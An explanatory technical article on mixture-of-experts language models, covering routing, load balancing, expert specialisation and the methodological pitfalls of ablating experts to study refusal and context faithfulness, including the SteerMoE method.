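# Ablating experts in mixture-of-experts language models to explain refusal and faithfulness

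## Mixture-of-experts models and the behaviours in question

A mixture-of-experts language model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer, and runs only a few of them on any given piece of text. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the design the dominant choice for scaling up language models. It saves computation because a model can hold many parameters (the numbers it learns in training) but use only a small part of them at a time. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each word or word-piece, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

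The design also lets researchers see which experts ran for every word-piece at every layer, so they can investigate whether a handful of experts is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. They look for experts that run more often when the model shows the behaviour, keep those experts from contributing, and see whether the behaviour changes. Papers call blocking experts in this way ablation, masking, deactivation or suppression. It takes little compute and seems to test whether the experts cause the behaviour, whereas counting how often they run shows only a correlation. How well it tests this depends a good deal on how the experts and the rest of the layer work together.

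### Inside the layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the result back to the vector. An ordinary "dense" model has one feed-forward network per layer, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks in parallel and a router, a small network that scores them for each token.

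Write $h$ for the vector that arrives, $N$ for the number of experts and $k$ for the number that will run. The router multiplies $h$ by a learned matrix $W$, which gives one score $z_i$ per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$z = W h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest values (top-k routing), rescales their values so that they again sum to one, runs those experts, and adds up their outputs with the rescaled values as weights:

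$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its gating weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The top two experts run, and their values are rescaled to gating weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two contribute nothing, and this would be true even if their scores were just below the second expert's.

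Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral with eight experts per layer, takes the softmax over only the scores of the two selected experts (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). This gives the same weights as taking the softmax over all the scores and then rescaling, because the terms for the other experts cancel in the division. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and others, does not rescale. It multiplies each selected expert's output by its original softmax value (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*), so the weights in the example would stay at 0.64 and 0.24. Whether a model rescales affects what suppressing an expert does to the rest of the layer's output.

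The router makes a new choice of experts for each token in each layer. Expert 5 in layer 3 has no particular connection with expert 5 in layer 4, so researchers count and suppress layer-expert pairs, each identifying one expert in one layer.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models add one or more shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. A shared expert is meant to learn what all text needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. Developers disagree about whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that ran 4 of 32 routed experts with one that ran 3 of 31 plus a shared expert, and the version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They note that the change cuts the possible combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also found no measurable gain in quality from a shared expert.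 In the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), however, models with no shared expert tended to do worse than models with one, though adding more brought little further improvement.

A shared expert runs on every token, whether the model refuses or complies, so comparing how often experts run cannot identify it as linked to refusal, however much it contributes. Mixtral and OLMoE have no shared experts, and neither do the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), so experiments on these models avoid this problem.

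Load balancing affects every model. A router in training tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, which then improve and attract still more. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any correction, its first layer began by sending all tokens to a single expert. Later a second one received some, and the rest sat in memory as what they call "dead weights". The standard remedy is an extra penalty during training:

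$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the routing probability that the expert receives over a batch of text. The penalty is large when the busiest experts also have the highest probabilities, so training pushes towards even use. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no penalty: each expert has a bias term, which training adjusts according to how far the expert's load is from the average. Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has a bias of this sort. Its router selects experts by score plus bias but computes the gating weights from the scores alone, as *GC-MoE K3* (2026) sets out. Part of what decides whether an expert runs in K3 is therefore a term that has nothing to do with the token at hand.

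Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, argue that training the router to use experts evenly can hide specialisation, because the experts that run most on a task may not be the ones that help most with it. Balancing does make usage a weaker sign of specialisation, but it works on averages over mixed text, so usage can still differ greatly between kinds of text. In OLMoE, the experts share general web pages fairly evenly, while one expert in the first layer receives nearly every token of scientific papers from arXiv.

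### How many experts there are to search

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Run per token in each layer | Layer-expert pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 128 | 4 | 4,608 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 82,432 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the larger of the two open models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the row for Kimi K3, the figure of 896 routed experts comes from *GC-MoE K3*, and the layer count comes from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, which lists 93 layers, one of them dense. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and about thirteen times as many pairs as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

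Mixtral's 256 pairs are few enough to study individually. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimated what each one contributes to arithmetic, to telling languages apart and to recalling capital cities. But a behaviour may depend on several experts together, and there are 32,640 ways to choose two pairs out of 256. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the number is close to 19 million. Running a benchmark on every combination is impractical, so researchers need a way to draw up a shortlist with little compute. Routing counts suit this because running the model over a set of texts yields the counts for every pair at once.

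Searching this many pairs can also produce false positives. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 61 of the 6,144 pairs in Qwen3-30B-A3B even if none of them were related to the behaviour.

### What experts specialise in

Jiang and colleagues found little evidence that the experts in Mixtral specialise by subject. They counted which experts ran on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts, in the first, middle and last layers. ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers produced nearly the same distribution, and only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed slightly. The choice of expert was more clearly related to syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did the spaces that indent lines of code. Neighbouring tokens also shared an expert more often than expected by chance. In the middle layer, 27.9% of consecutive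 tokens in arXiv papers had the same first-choice expert, compared with 12.5% under random assignment.

Later the same year, OLMoE reported that experts do specialise by subject. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what share of a subject's tokens reaches each expert, which would be 12.5% under even routing, and found many experts far above or below that. Experts also specialised by vocabulary. In one middle layer, one expert received most occurrences of words such as "God", "Quran" and "Holy", and another received "brother", "daughter" and "husband". The same measure showed almost no specialisation by subject in Mixtral, so the two early findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models themselves differ. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a single dense network and stayed similar, but this is a guess, since Mistral has not documented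 the training in detail. Another possible explanation is that Mixtral has 8 large experts per layer, while OLMoE has 64 small ones.

Herbst and colleagues argue that subject and syntax are both the wrong level of detail for describing what experts do. They had a language model read the passages on which an expert contributed most and write a one-sentence label for it, then had a second model check the label against fresh passages. Across selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a model from Baidu, most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels tend to name small jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or continuing the suffixes of chemical names. Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences meant to trigger 30 of OLMoE's experts, and in most cases the targeted expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word.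 They present this as causal evidence, which is a bit strong, because they measured what each expert contributed to the prediction but did not remove the expert to see whether the model would still predict the same word.

The question is still open. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) examined ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and reported that experts for particular subjects do exist.

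If the small-jobs view is even roughly right, anyone looking for a refusal expert could pick the wrong one. Refusals share stock wording, especially apologies, so an expert that runs more often in refusals may handle the phrasing of apologies and have no part in whether the model refuses.

### Refusal and context faithfulness

Refusal is declining a harmful request. It is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model declines. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that the company claims an average refusal rate of 96.6% over three public tests for Mistral Large 4, its trillion-parameter open model. A model too damaged to write coherent sentences also stops refusing, so a fall in the refusal rate after ablation means little unless researchers check that the model can still do other things.

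Models acquire much of their refusal behaviour late, when developers fine-tune them to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised OLMoE's score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests while still answering safe ones, from 59.7 to 84.1. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after 1% of the initial training, up to about 60% of the router's choices matched those of the finished model, and that fine-tuning hardly changed the overall distribution of tokens across experts. This suggests that refusal training mostly alters experts that already serve other functions, and gives little reason to expect a set of experts reserved for refusing. The evidence is weak, however, because routing on harmful requests could change substantially without affecting the overall distribution.

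Context faithfulness is answering from the supplied document, even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. It matters in any system that looks up documents and has a model answer from them. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that Google developed the iPod. When asked who developed it, a faithful model answers "Google" and an unfaithful one answers "Apple". Many tests deliberately alter the document in this way, making the faithful answer false, because when the document agrees with the model's memory, the answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

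In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that an explanation of a model's output points to the evidence the model actually used. Other researchers ask whether the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is faithful in this sense. A model can answer strictly from the document and still give a misleading account of how it reached its answer.

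Research on refusal and research on context faithfulness both identify experts whose use is associated with the behaviour, then suppress them to test their effect. To find these experts, Fayyaz and colleagues run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, such as the same question with and without its document, and rank experts by the difference in how often the router selects them. Bai and colleagues, concerned about load balancing, first retrain only the router on questions about documents, then take the experts it selects most often. Selection alone doesn't show that an expert contributes to the behaviour. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert's output may be close to zero, and the texts in a comparison may also differ in length, topic or phrasing. Researchers therefore suppress the listed experts and compare the model's refusal rate or faithfulness with that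 of the intact model on the same test.

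## What switching off an expert can show

Suppose a model declines 90% of the harmful requests in a test set, but only 60% after researchers suppress twenty layer-expert pairs. It's tempting to conclude that those twenty experts make the model refuse. That could mean four different things, and the experiment supports some of them much better than others:

- *Association*: the router selects the experts more often when the behaviour occurs.
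- *Necessity*: the behaviour weakens without them.
- *Sufficiency*: activating them produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent.
- *Specificity*: removing them affects this behaviour more than it affects others.

We can infer little from an expert's association with refusal about whether it is necessary or sufficient for refusal. An expert for apologetic wording could be associated with refusal even if the model would still refuse without it. A shared expert, which is active for every token, could be necessary but show no association. An expert can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two experts is enough to make the model refuse.

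Suppression bears most directly on necessity. Write $r(S)$ for the behaviour's rate with a set $S$ of experts suppressed, and $r(\varnothing)$ for its rate in the unmodified model. The effect of suppressing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = r(S) - r(\varnothing)$$

which in the example is −30 percentage points. Strictly speaking, the experts are necessary only if refusal disappears without them. Papers use the word more loosely, for any clear drop, and "contribute to" would often be more accurate.

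### From association to effect

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested how well an expert's usage predicts its effect in OLMoE and two other models. For each token, they ranked the active experts by a usage statistic, such as how often the router selects each one across a whole corpus. They then zeroed the output of the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much each removal worsened next-token prediction. They tried four statistics at five layers in each model. The average difference was below 0.23 standard deviations in all 60 comparisons, and none passed their significance tests.

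This is evidence against using routing counts to judge an expert's importance, but it doesn't settle whether they can identify the experts that matter for refusal. The statistics measure how much an expert runs on Wikipedia text overall, whereas a contrast set measures the difference in its use between two kinds of text, which might predict importance better. With 200 tokens per comparison, the test could also have missed small effects.

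The tools for going beyond association are older than the work on experts. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed them from statistics, where the stock example is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on their recovery. The drug therefore has a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention step, each of which moves information between tokens.)

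Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a given neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to its value for "man". To measure how much bypasses the neuron, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In a similar pronoun test on the small version of GPT-2, intervening on ten attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

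Switching off a set of experts can show that refusal depends on them, but not that they carry the information that a request is harmful. Switching off an expert that the model needs for any fluent English would also stop it from refusing. A more precise test, for mediation, would replace the experts' outputs on a harmless request with those they produce on a harmful one, and check whether the model refuses.

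Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did something similar for facts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They took prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and added noise to the subject's vectors, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer (Virginia) over a wrong one (Milan). Then they restored parts of the noise-free run and measured how far the preference recovered.

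In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90 on the scale of the model's raw scores. Restoring a single expert's share of that output raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the average for other active experts in the layer. In Mixtral, the single expert chosen for the test did worse than the other active experts, but the pair selected by the router did better than other pairs. A single expert can therefore contribute a good deal in one model, while in another only the pair stands out. Even the Qwen3 expert was sufficient only in a weak sense, since restoring it never made the right answer the model's top choice.

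### Suppression usually brings in a substitute

Researchers commonly suppress an expert by setting its router score to minus infinity before the top-k selection. The router then cannot select it, and the highest-scoring expert not already selected takes its place.

Take a layer with four experts, A to D, whose router probabilities for some token are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and let $k$ be 2. The intact layer runs A and B with gating weights of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. With A excluded, it runs B and C with weights of 0.30/0.45 = 0.667 and 0.15/0.45 = 0.333. The layer's output changes by

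$$y' - y = -0.625\,E_A(h) + 0.292\,E_B(h) + 0.333\,E_C(h)$$

so A's output disappears, B's grows by 78%, and C's appears where there was none. A change in the model's behaviour could come from any of the three.

There are other ways to take A out, and they leave the layer in quite different states:

| Treatment of A | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact layer) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
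| Excluded, C steps in | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Set to zero, no replacement | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Set to zero, B rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replaced by its average output | 0.625, on the average | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |

Excluding an expert and setting its output to zero can give different results. Suppose each expert adds a fixed amount, multiplied by its gating weight, to a refusal score. If A, B and C each contribute 1, the intact score is 1. Excluding A leaves the score at 1, because C replaces A and contributes the same amount, while setting A to zero cuts it to 0.375. Now suppose A contributes 0, B contributes 1 and C contributes −2. The intact score is 0.375, and setting A to zero correctly leaves it unchanged. Excluding A lowers it to 0, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute C's effect to A.

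It is an open question how similar a real substitute is to the expert it replaces. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) hypothesizes that tokens pass to experts with similar functions in late layers, where the router in the model it examined spread its probabilities thinly. But Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the training loss scores only the route a token took, so training never checked what C would have done with a token that went to A and B.

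Setting A to zero avoids the substitute but shrinks the layer's output. Exclusion also shrinks the output in models that do not rescale gating weights, such as OLMoE. In the example, the intact weights would be 0.50 and 0.30, and exclusion would change them to 0.30 and 0.15, reducing the total from 0.80 to 0.45. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) works through these sums and compares four ways of disabling the same experts. Rescaling the remaining experts' weights without adding a replacement raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than the other three methods did. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B was less accurate when fine-tuned with this rescaling than without it. The paper suggests this is probably because rescaling makes the layer's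 output larger than what later layers were trained on.

Removing an expert can reduce performance even when the total gating weight stays the same. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) tested rules for replacing a removed expert with a surviving one. Using the nearest surviving expert, with every gating weight unchanged, reduced performance with every router in the comparison. The loss must therefore come from what the substitute does.

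Lu and colleagues left the routing unchanged, with no replacement or rescaling. They note that their results measure what an expert contributed under the routing that occurred, not what would happen if the router could choose again. Both are reasonable to measure, but fixed routing comes closer to testing whether expert A contributes to refusal in the intact model. Letting the router choose again tests whether the model refuses less once other experts have taken over A's tokens.

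An expert's local importance can differ a lot from the effect of removing it. *RAZOR* (2026) made 192 single-expert removals in each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and let the router reselect each time. Three scores of local importance correlated only weakly with the resulting change in the model's predictions, at 0.31 to 0.34 in the Qwen model and 0.10 to 0.19 in the GLM model.

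### Zero, average and optimal replacements

Even without a substitute expert, some value has to replace the expert's output, and zero is not a neutral choice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone. The missing last word should be "Mary". They found that setting attention heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they used average outputs instead. They suggest that later parts of a model may rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes along with the information.

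Using an average also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have kept some of the information they wanted to remove, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. Similarly, an expert's average output over harmful requests would preserve whatever that expert does for all harmful requests, which may be what a refusal experiment is meant to remove.

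Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement matters so much. Replacing a component's output can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes information about the input. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing: later layers receive a value that would normally mean something else, or one that they never met in training. Only deletion says anything about the component's importance. Li and Janson therefore replace the output with whatever constant does the least damage:

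$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected damage is the average of the damage done by each constant it could take, which is at least the damage done by the best one.

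On the task with Mary and John, the optimal constant did 11.1% of the damage that a zero did for the median component, and 33.0% of the damage that an average did. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing. These figures are for attention heads and feed-forward networks in a small dense model, and the share for experts could be quite different. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeros and averages as different doses of one intervention, some of which push a component outside its normal range.

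Li and Janson's guarantee does not cover excluding an expert and letting another replace it. Expert C computes its output from the same vector $h$ that A would have received, so the replacement depends on the input. It can do less damage than the best constant if C resembles A, but it can also do much more.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In the GPT-2 study, Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that copy the right name into the output. When they knocked out all of these "name movers" at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name, had started doing so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and guessed that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a model.

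McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, the score of the model's preferred answer fell, but later layers made up about 70% of the drop. Part of this repair came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, and the rest came from late feed-forward networks that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

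Some of this may be how the model normally works rather than a response to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous one added on nearly every token, and cancels more when the previous layer adds more. If expert layers do the same, suppressing an expert also reduces how much the next layer cancels, so the measured effect understates what the expert was adding.

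Engmann and colleagues found a great deal of redundancy in OLMoE. They set up to seven of a token's eight experts to zero at a single layer, without replacing them. In the early and middle layers they tested, the average loss on the next token rose by no more than 0.083 nats, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, however, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats on average, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

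These averages combine very different effects on individual tokens. Even in the last layer, removing seven experts hardly changed the loss on the median token, but it raised the loss by more than 2.6 nats on each of the worst-affected 5% of tokens. A behaviour that depends on a few tokens could therefore change sharply with little change in the average loss. Refusal may be one such behaviour, because it may depend on the opening words of a reply.

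*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested how removing one expert affected particular concepts, such as religion and clock times. On 64 prompts per concept, it compared removing an expert that the model had naturally selected with removing a matched expert unrelated to the concept. Removing the selected expert did not reliably cause a larger drop in the probability of suitable words. The model may have compensated for the missing expert. For clock times, a drop would also have been hard to detect because the intact model already put 99.98% of its probability on suitable words.

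A null result is therefore weak evidence that an expert does nothing. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests with expert A suppressed, 90% with B suppressed, and 10% with both suppressed. Each single test gives an effect of zero, and together the two experts account for nearly all refusals. The quantity that exposes this is the effect of B once A is already gone:

$$\Delta(B \mid A) = r(\{A, B\}) - r(\{A\})$$

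In this example it is −80 points, compared with 0 when A is present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this contrast to find dormant backups in transformers. The analyst removes a set of components already known to matter, then ranks every other component by how much its own ablation effect grows. Applied to experts, this would take far less computation than testing all pairs, since once one expert is known, Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 6,143 remaining candidates. But the method needs a good starting set, and if refusal had three independent backups, removing one of them would not reveal the others.

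### General damage

A large effect can also mislead, because removing some experts impairs nearly everything the model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small number of experts whose removal made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produce repetitive text and lose the ability to reason. The distribution of these experts across the model stayed much the same for general prose, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code.

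*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that masking the experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses across all subjects sharply reduced its correct answers on a standard knowledge test. The share of questions it left unanswered, 3% in the intact model, rose substantially. Such damage can raise or lower a measured refusal rate, depending on the scoring. The rate falls if the scorer looks for apologetic phrases, because repeated nonsense then counts as compliance, but it rises if the scorer counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal. Measures of context faithfulness have a similar problem, since a damaged model may fail to give the document's answer without having switched to its own memory.

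Showing that removing experts affects a specific behaviour, rather than causing general damage, requires measuring other behaviours too. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this in Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. They used routing records to pick a family of 16 experts for each of six abilities: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They fixed the families and their criteria before removing anything. A family counted as a module if removing it hurt its own ability more than removing random sets of 16 experts did, and if the effect on every other ability was at most a third as large.

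Only the Arabic family passed under the strictest statistics. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token, roughly a sixfold rise in perplexity, and raised the loss on English, the next most affected language, by 0.43. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss by 1.29 nats on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic, almost exactly a third as much, and the result for Spanish depended on which collection of texts was used. Five of the six families had a real effect on their own ability, so someone who measured only the targeted ability could have reported five modules.

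The choice of measure mattered just as much. Removing the code experts didn't change the model's accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it had the largest effect of any non-language family on how well the model predicted the text of such problems. Removing the mathematics experts lowered scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, yet the damage looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured only the likelihood of short solutions. The accuracy tests were small, with 25 problems in mathematics, so the accuracy figures are rough.

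Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics and code share machinery. They did not test refusal, which combines stock phrases that a router could easily detect with a judgement about harm that presumably draws on general understanding. If so, the phrasing could be specific to a few experts even though the judgement is not.

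### Changed routing in later layers

Suppressing an expert also affects which experts run afterwards. Let $d$ be the change in the vector that reaches a later layer. Leaving aside normalisation, that layer's router scores shift from $z$ to $z + Wd$. A previously unselected expert $j$ overtakes a selected expert $i$ when

$$(Wd)_j - (Wd)_i > z_i - z_j$$

If the lowest-scoring selected expert has a score of 1.00 and the next expert has 0.98, a relative shift of just over 0.02 is enough to swap them. The change then affects later layers and, through attention, later tokens. Suppressing twenty layer-expert pairs may therefore change which experts are selected in many other places.

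If suppressing an expert in layer 10 lowers refusal only because layer 20 then selects different experts, the layer 10 expert is still a cause of the refusal. But it doesn't perform the refusal, and an explanation based only on that expert would leave out the experts in layer 20.

The local change can be measured separately from its consequences. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) does this for a router that also receives a running state. It removes the state's contribution and recomputes that one router's selection with the incoming vector held fixed. It does not pass the new selection on, so it measures only the local change.

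The mediation approach of Vig and colleagues suggests a way to measure how much of the effect of suppressing experts comes from changes in later routing. The experimenter would suppress the experts twice, once letting later routers choose freely and once holding them to the selections and gating weights of the unmodified run. The difference between the two effects is the part due to changed routing. The experimenter has to measure both effects on the same fixed text, for instance as the probability that the model assigns to a given refusal, because once two runs generate different words, their later tokens no longer correspond.

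## SteerMoE: suppressing experts to change faithfulness and refusal

In their method, SteerMoE, Fayyaz and colleagues first rank layer-expert pairs on a contrast set. They then suppress some of the top-ranked experts, force others to run, or do both while the model is tested on a benchmark. Across six open models, they report gains of up to 27 percentage points in context faithfulness and up to 20 in safety.

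Both of those headline figures come from experiments with forced activation, so neither shows the effect of switching experts off alone. The paper also tests suppression alone, with smaller and more mixed results.

### The risk difference

To rank the experts, Fayyaz and colleagues take the share of tokens for which the router selects an expert on one side of the contrast set and subtract its share on the other side. For expert $i$ in layer $\ell$, this gives the risk difference:

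$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \frac{A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A^{(2)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(2)}}$$

$A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}$ is the number of tokens on the first side for which the expert runs, and $N^{(1)}$ is the number of tokens on that side. The terms for the second side are defined the same way. If an expert runs on 300 of 2,000 tokens on the first side and 100 of 2,000 on the second, its selection rates are 0.15 and 0.05, and its risk difference is 0.10. A positive value links the expert to the first side's behaviour, and a negative value to the second's. To strengthen the first behaviour, SteerMoE can suppress the experts with the most negative values, force those with the most positive values to run, or do both.

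The formula omits gating weights, so an expert that the router selects with a weight of 0.02 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.60. Because it pools tokens across all texts, a long text also influences the ranking more than a short one.

The odds ratio is a common alternative for comparing two rates. It divides the odds of selection, $p/(1-p)$, on one side by the odds on the other, and is about 3.35 for the expert above. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer the risk difference because it is easy to interpret as the absolute change in how often an expert runs.

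The risk difference also suits suppression better than the odds ratio. Suppose another expert runs on 4 of the 2,000 tokens on the first side and 1 of the 2,000 on the second. Its odds ratio is about 4.0, which would rank it above the first expert, although suppressing it would directly affect only 5 of the 4,000 tokens. Its risk difference is 0.0015, which would put it near the bottom of the list.

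The ICLR 2026 version of the paper compares the two rankings in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Suppressing 500 experts chosen by risk difference raised accuracy on MQuAKE, one of the faithfulness tests, from 81% to 97%, while suppressing 500 chosen by log-odds raised it only to 82%.

However, the risk difference can overlook rarely used experts. An expert that runs on at most 2% of the tokens on either side can't have a risk difference above 0.02, however much it matters on those tokens. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a long tail of such experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On a set of mathematics problems, several experts each ran on more than 10% of the tokens, while many others ran on less than 2%. Pruning experiments on the model showed that frequency alone was an unreliable guide to an expert's importance. Ranking by risk difference is therefore a reasonable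 way to find experts whose suppression will change a lot of computation, but it could miss a rarely used expert with a decisive role.

### Suppression and forced activation

SteerMoE edits the router's scores and leaves the experts unchanged. It gives a suppressed expert a score just below the lowest in its layer, and a forced expert a score just above the highest. The layer then recomputes the softmax and selects its top $k$ experts as usual. If at least $k$ experts in the layer are not suppressed, a suppressed expert never runs, and the highest-scoring unselected expert takes its place.

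Forcing an expert on is more disruptive. In the four-expert layer from the discussion of substitutes, the router gave A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the intact layer ran A and B. If SteerMoE forces D on, B drops out and the layer runs D and A with almost exactly half the weight each, even though D had the lowest probability for this token. The intervention applies throughout the text, so D supplies half of the weighted output for every other token too.

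Fayyaz and colleagues give several reasons for preferring suppression:

- The models run fewer than 20% of their experts on a typical token, so forcing one into that small group changes the output a lot, and may do harm if the expert doesn't suit the token.
- An expert linked to a behaviour is rarely useful on every token. Suppression leaves the router free to choose among all the other experts.
- Load balancing in training should have made the models able to cope without a particular expert, because similar ones can take over.
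- Forcing an expert on requires a decision about how much weight it should get. A suppressed expert simply doesn't run.

SteerMoE also measures how forcing experts on and suppressing them affect fluency in Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing up to 1,000 experts. Fluency fell much sooner when experts were forced on.

Part of that gap arises because the interventions differ in size. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 8/128 of the tokens, or 6.25%. Suppressing it changes the selection on those tokens, while forcing it on changes the selection on the other 93.75%, which is fifteen times as many. In Mixtral, where the average expert runs on a quarter of the tokens, the ratio is only three to one. Suppressing a given number of experts would therefore look gentler than forcing on the same number, even if those experts did nothing special.

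The argument that similar experts take over for suppressed ones supports using suppression to steer a model without breaking it. But it also suggests that suppression is less reliable for learning what an expert does, because a substitute that preserves fluency may also hide the expert's contribution to the behaviour under study.

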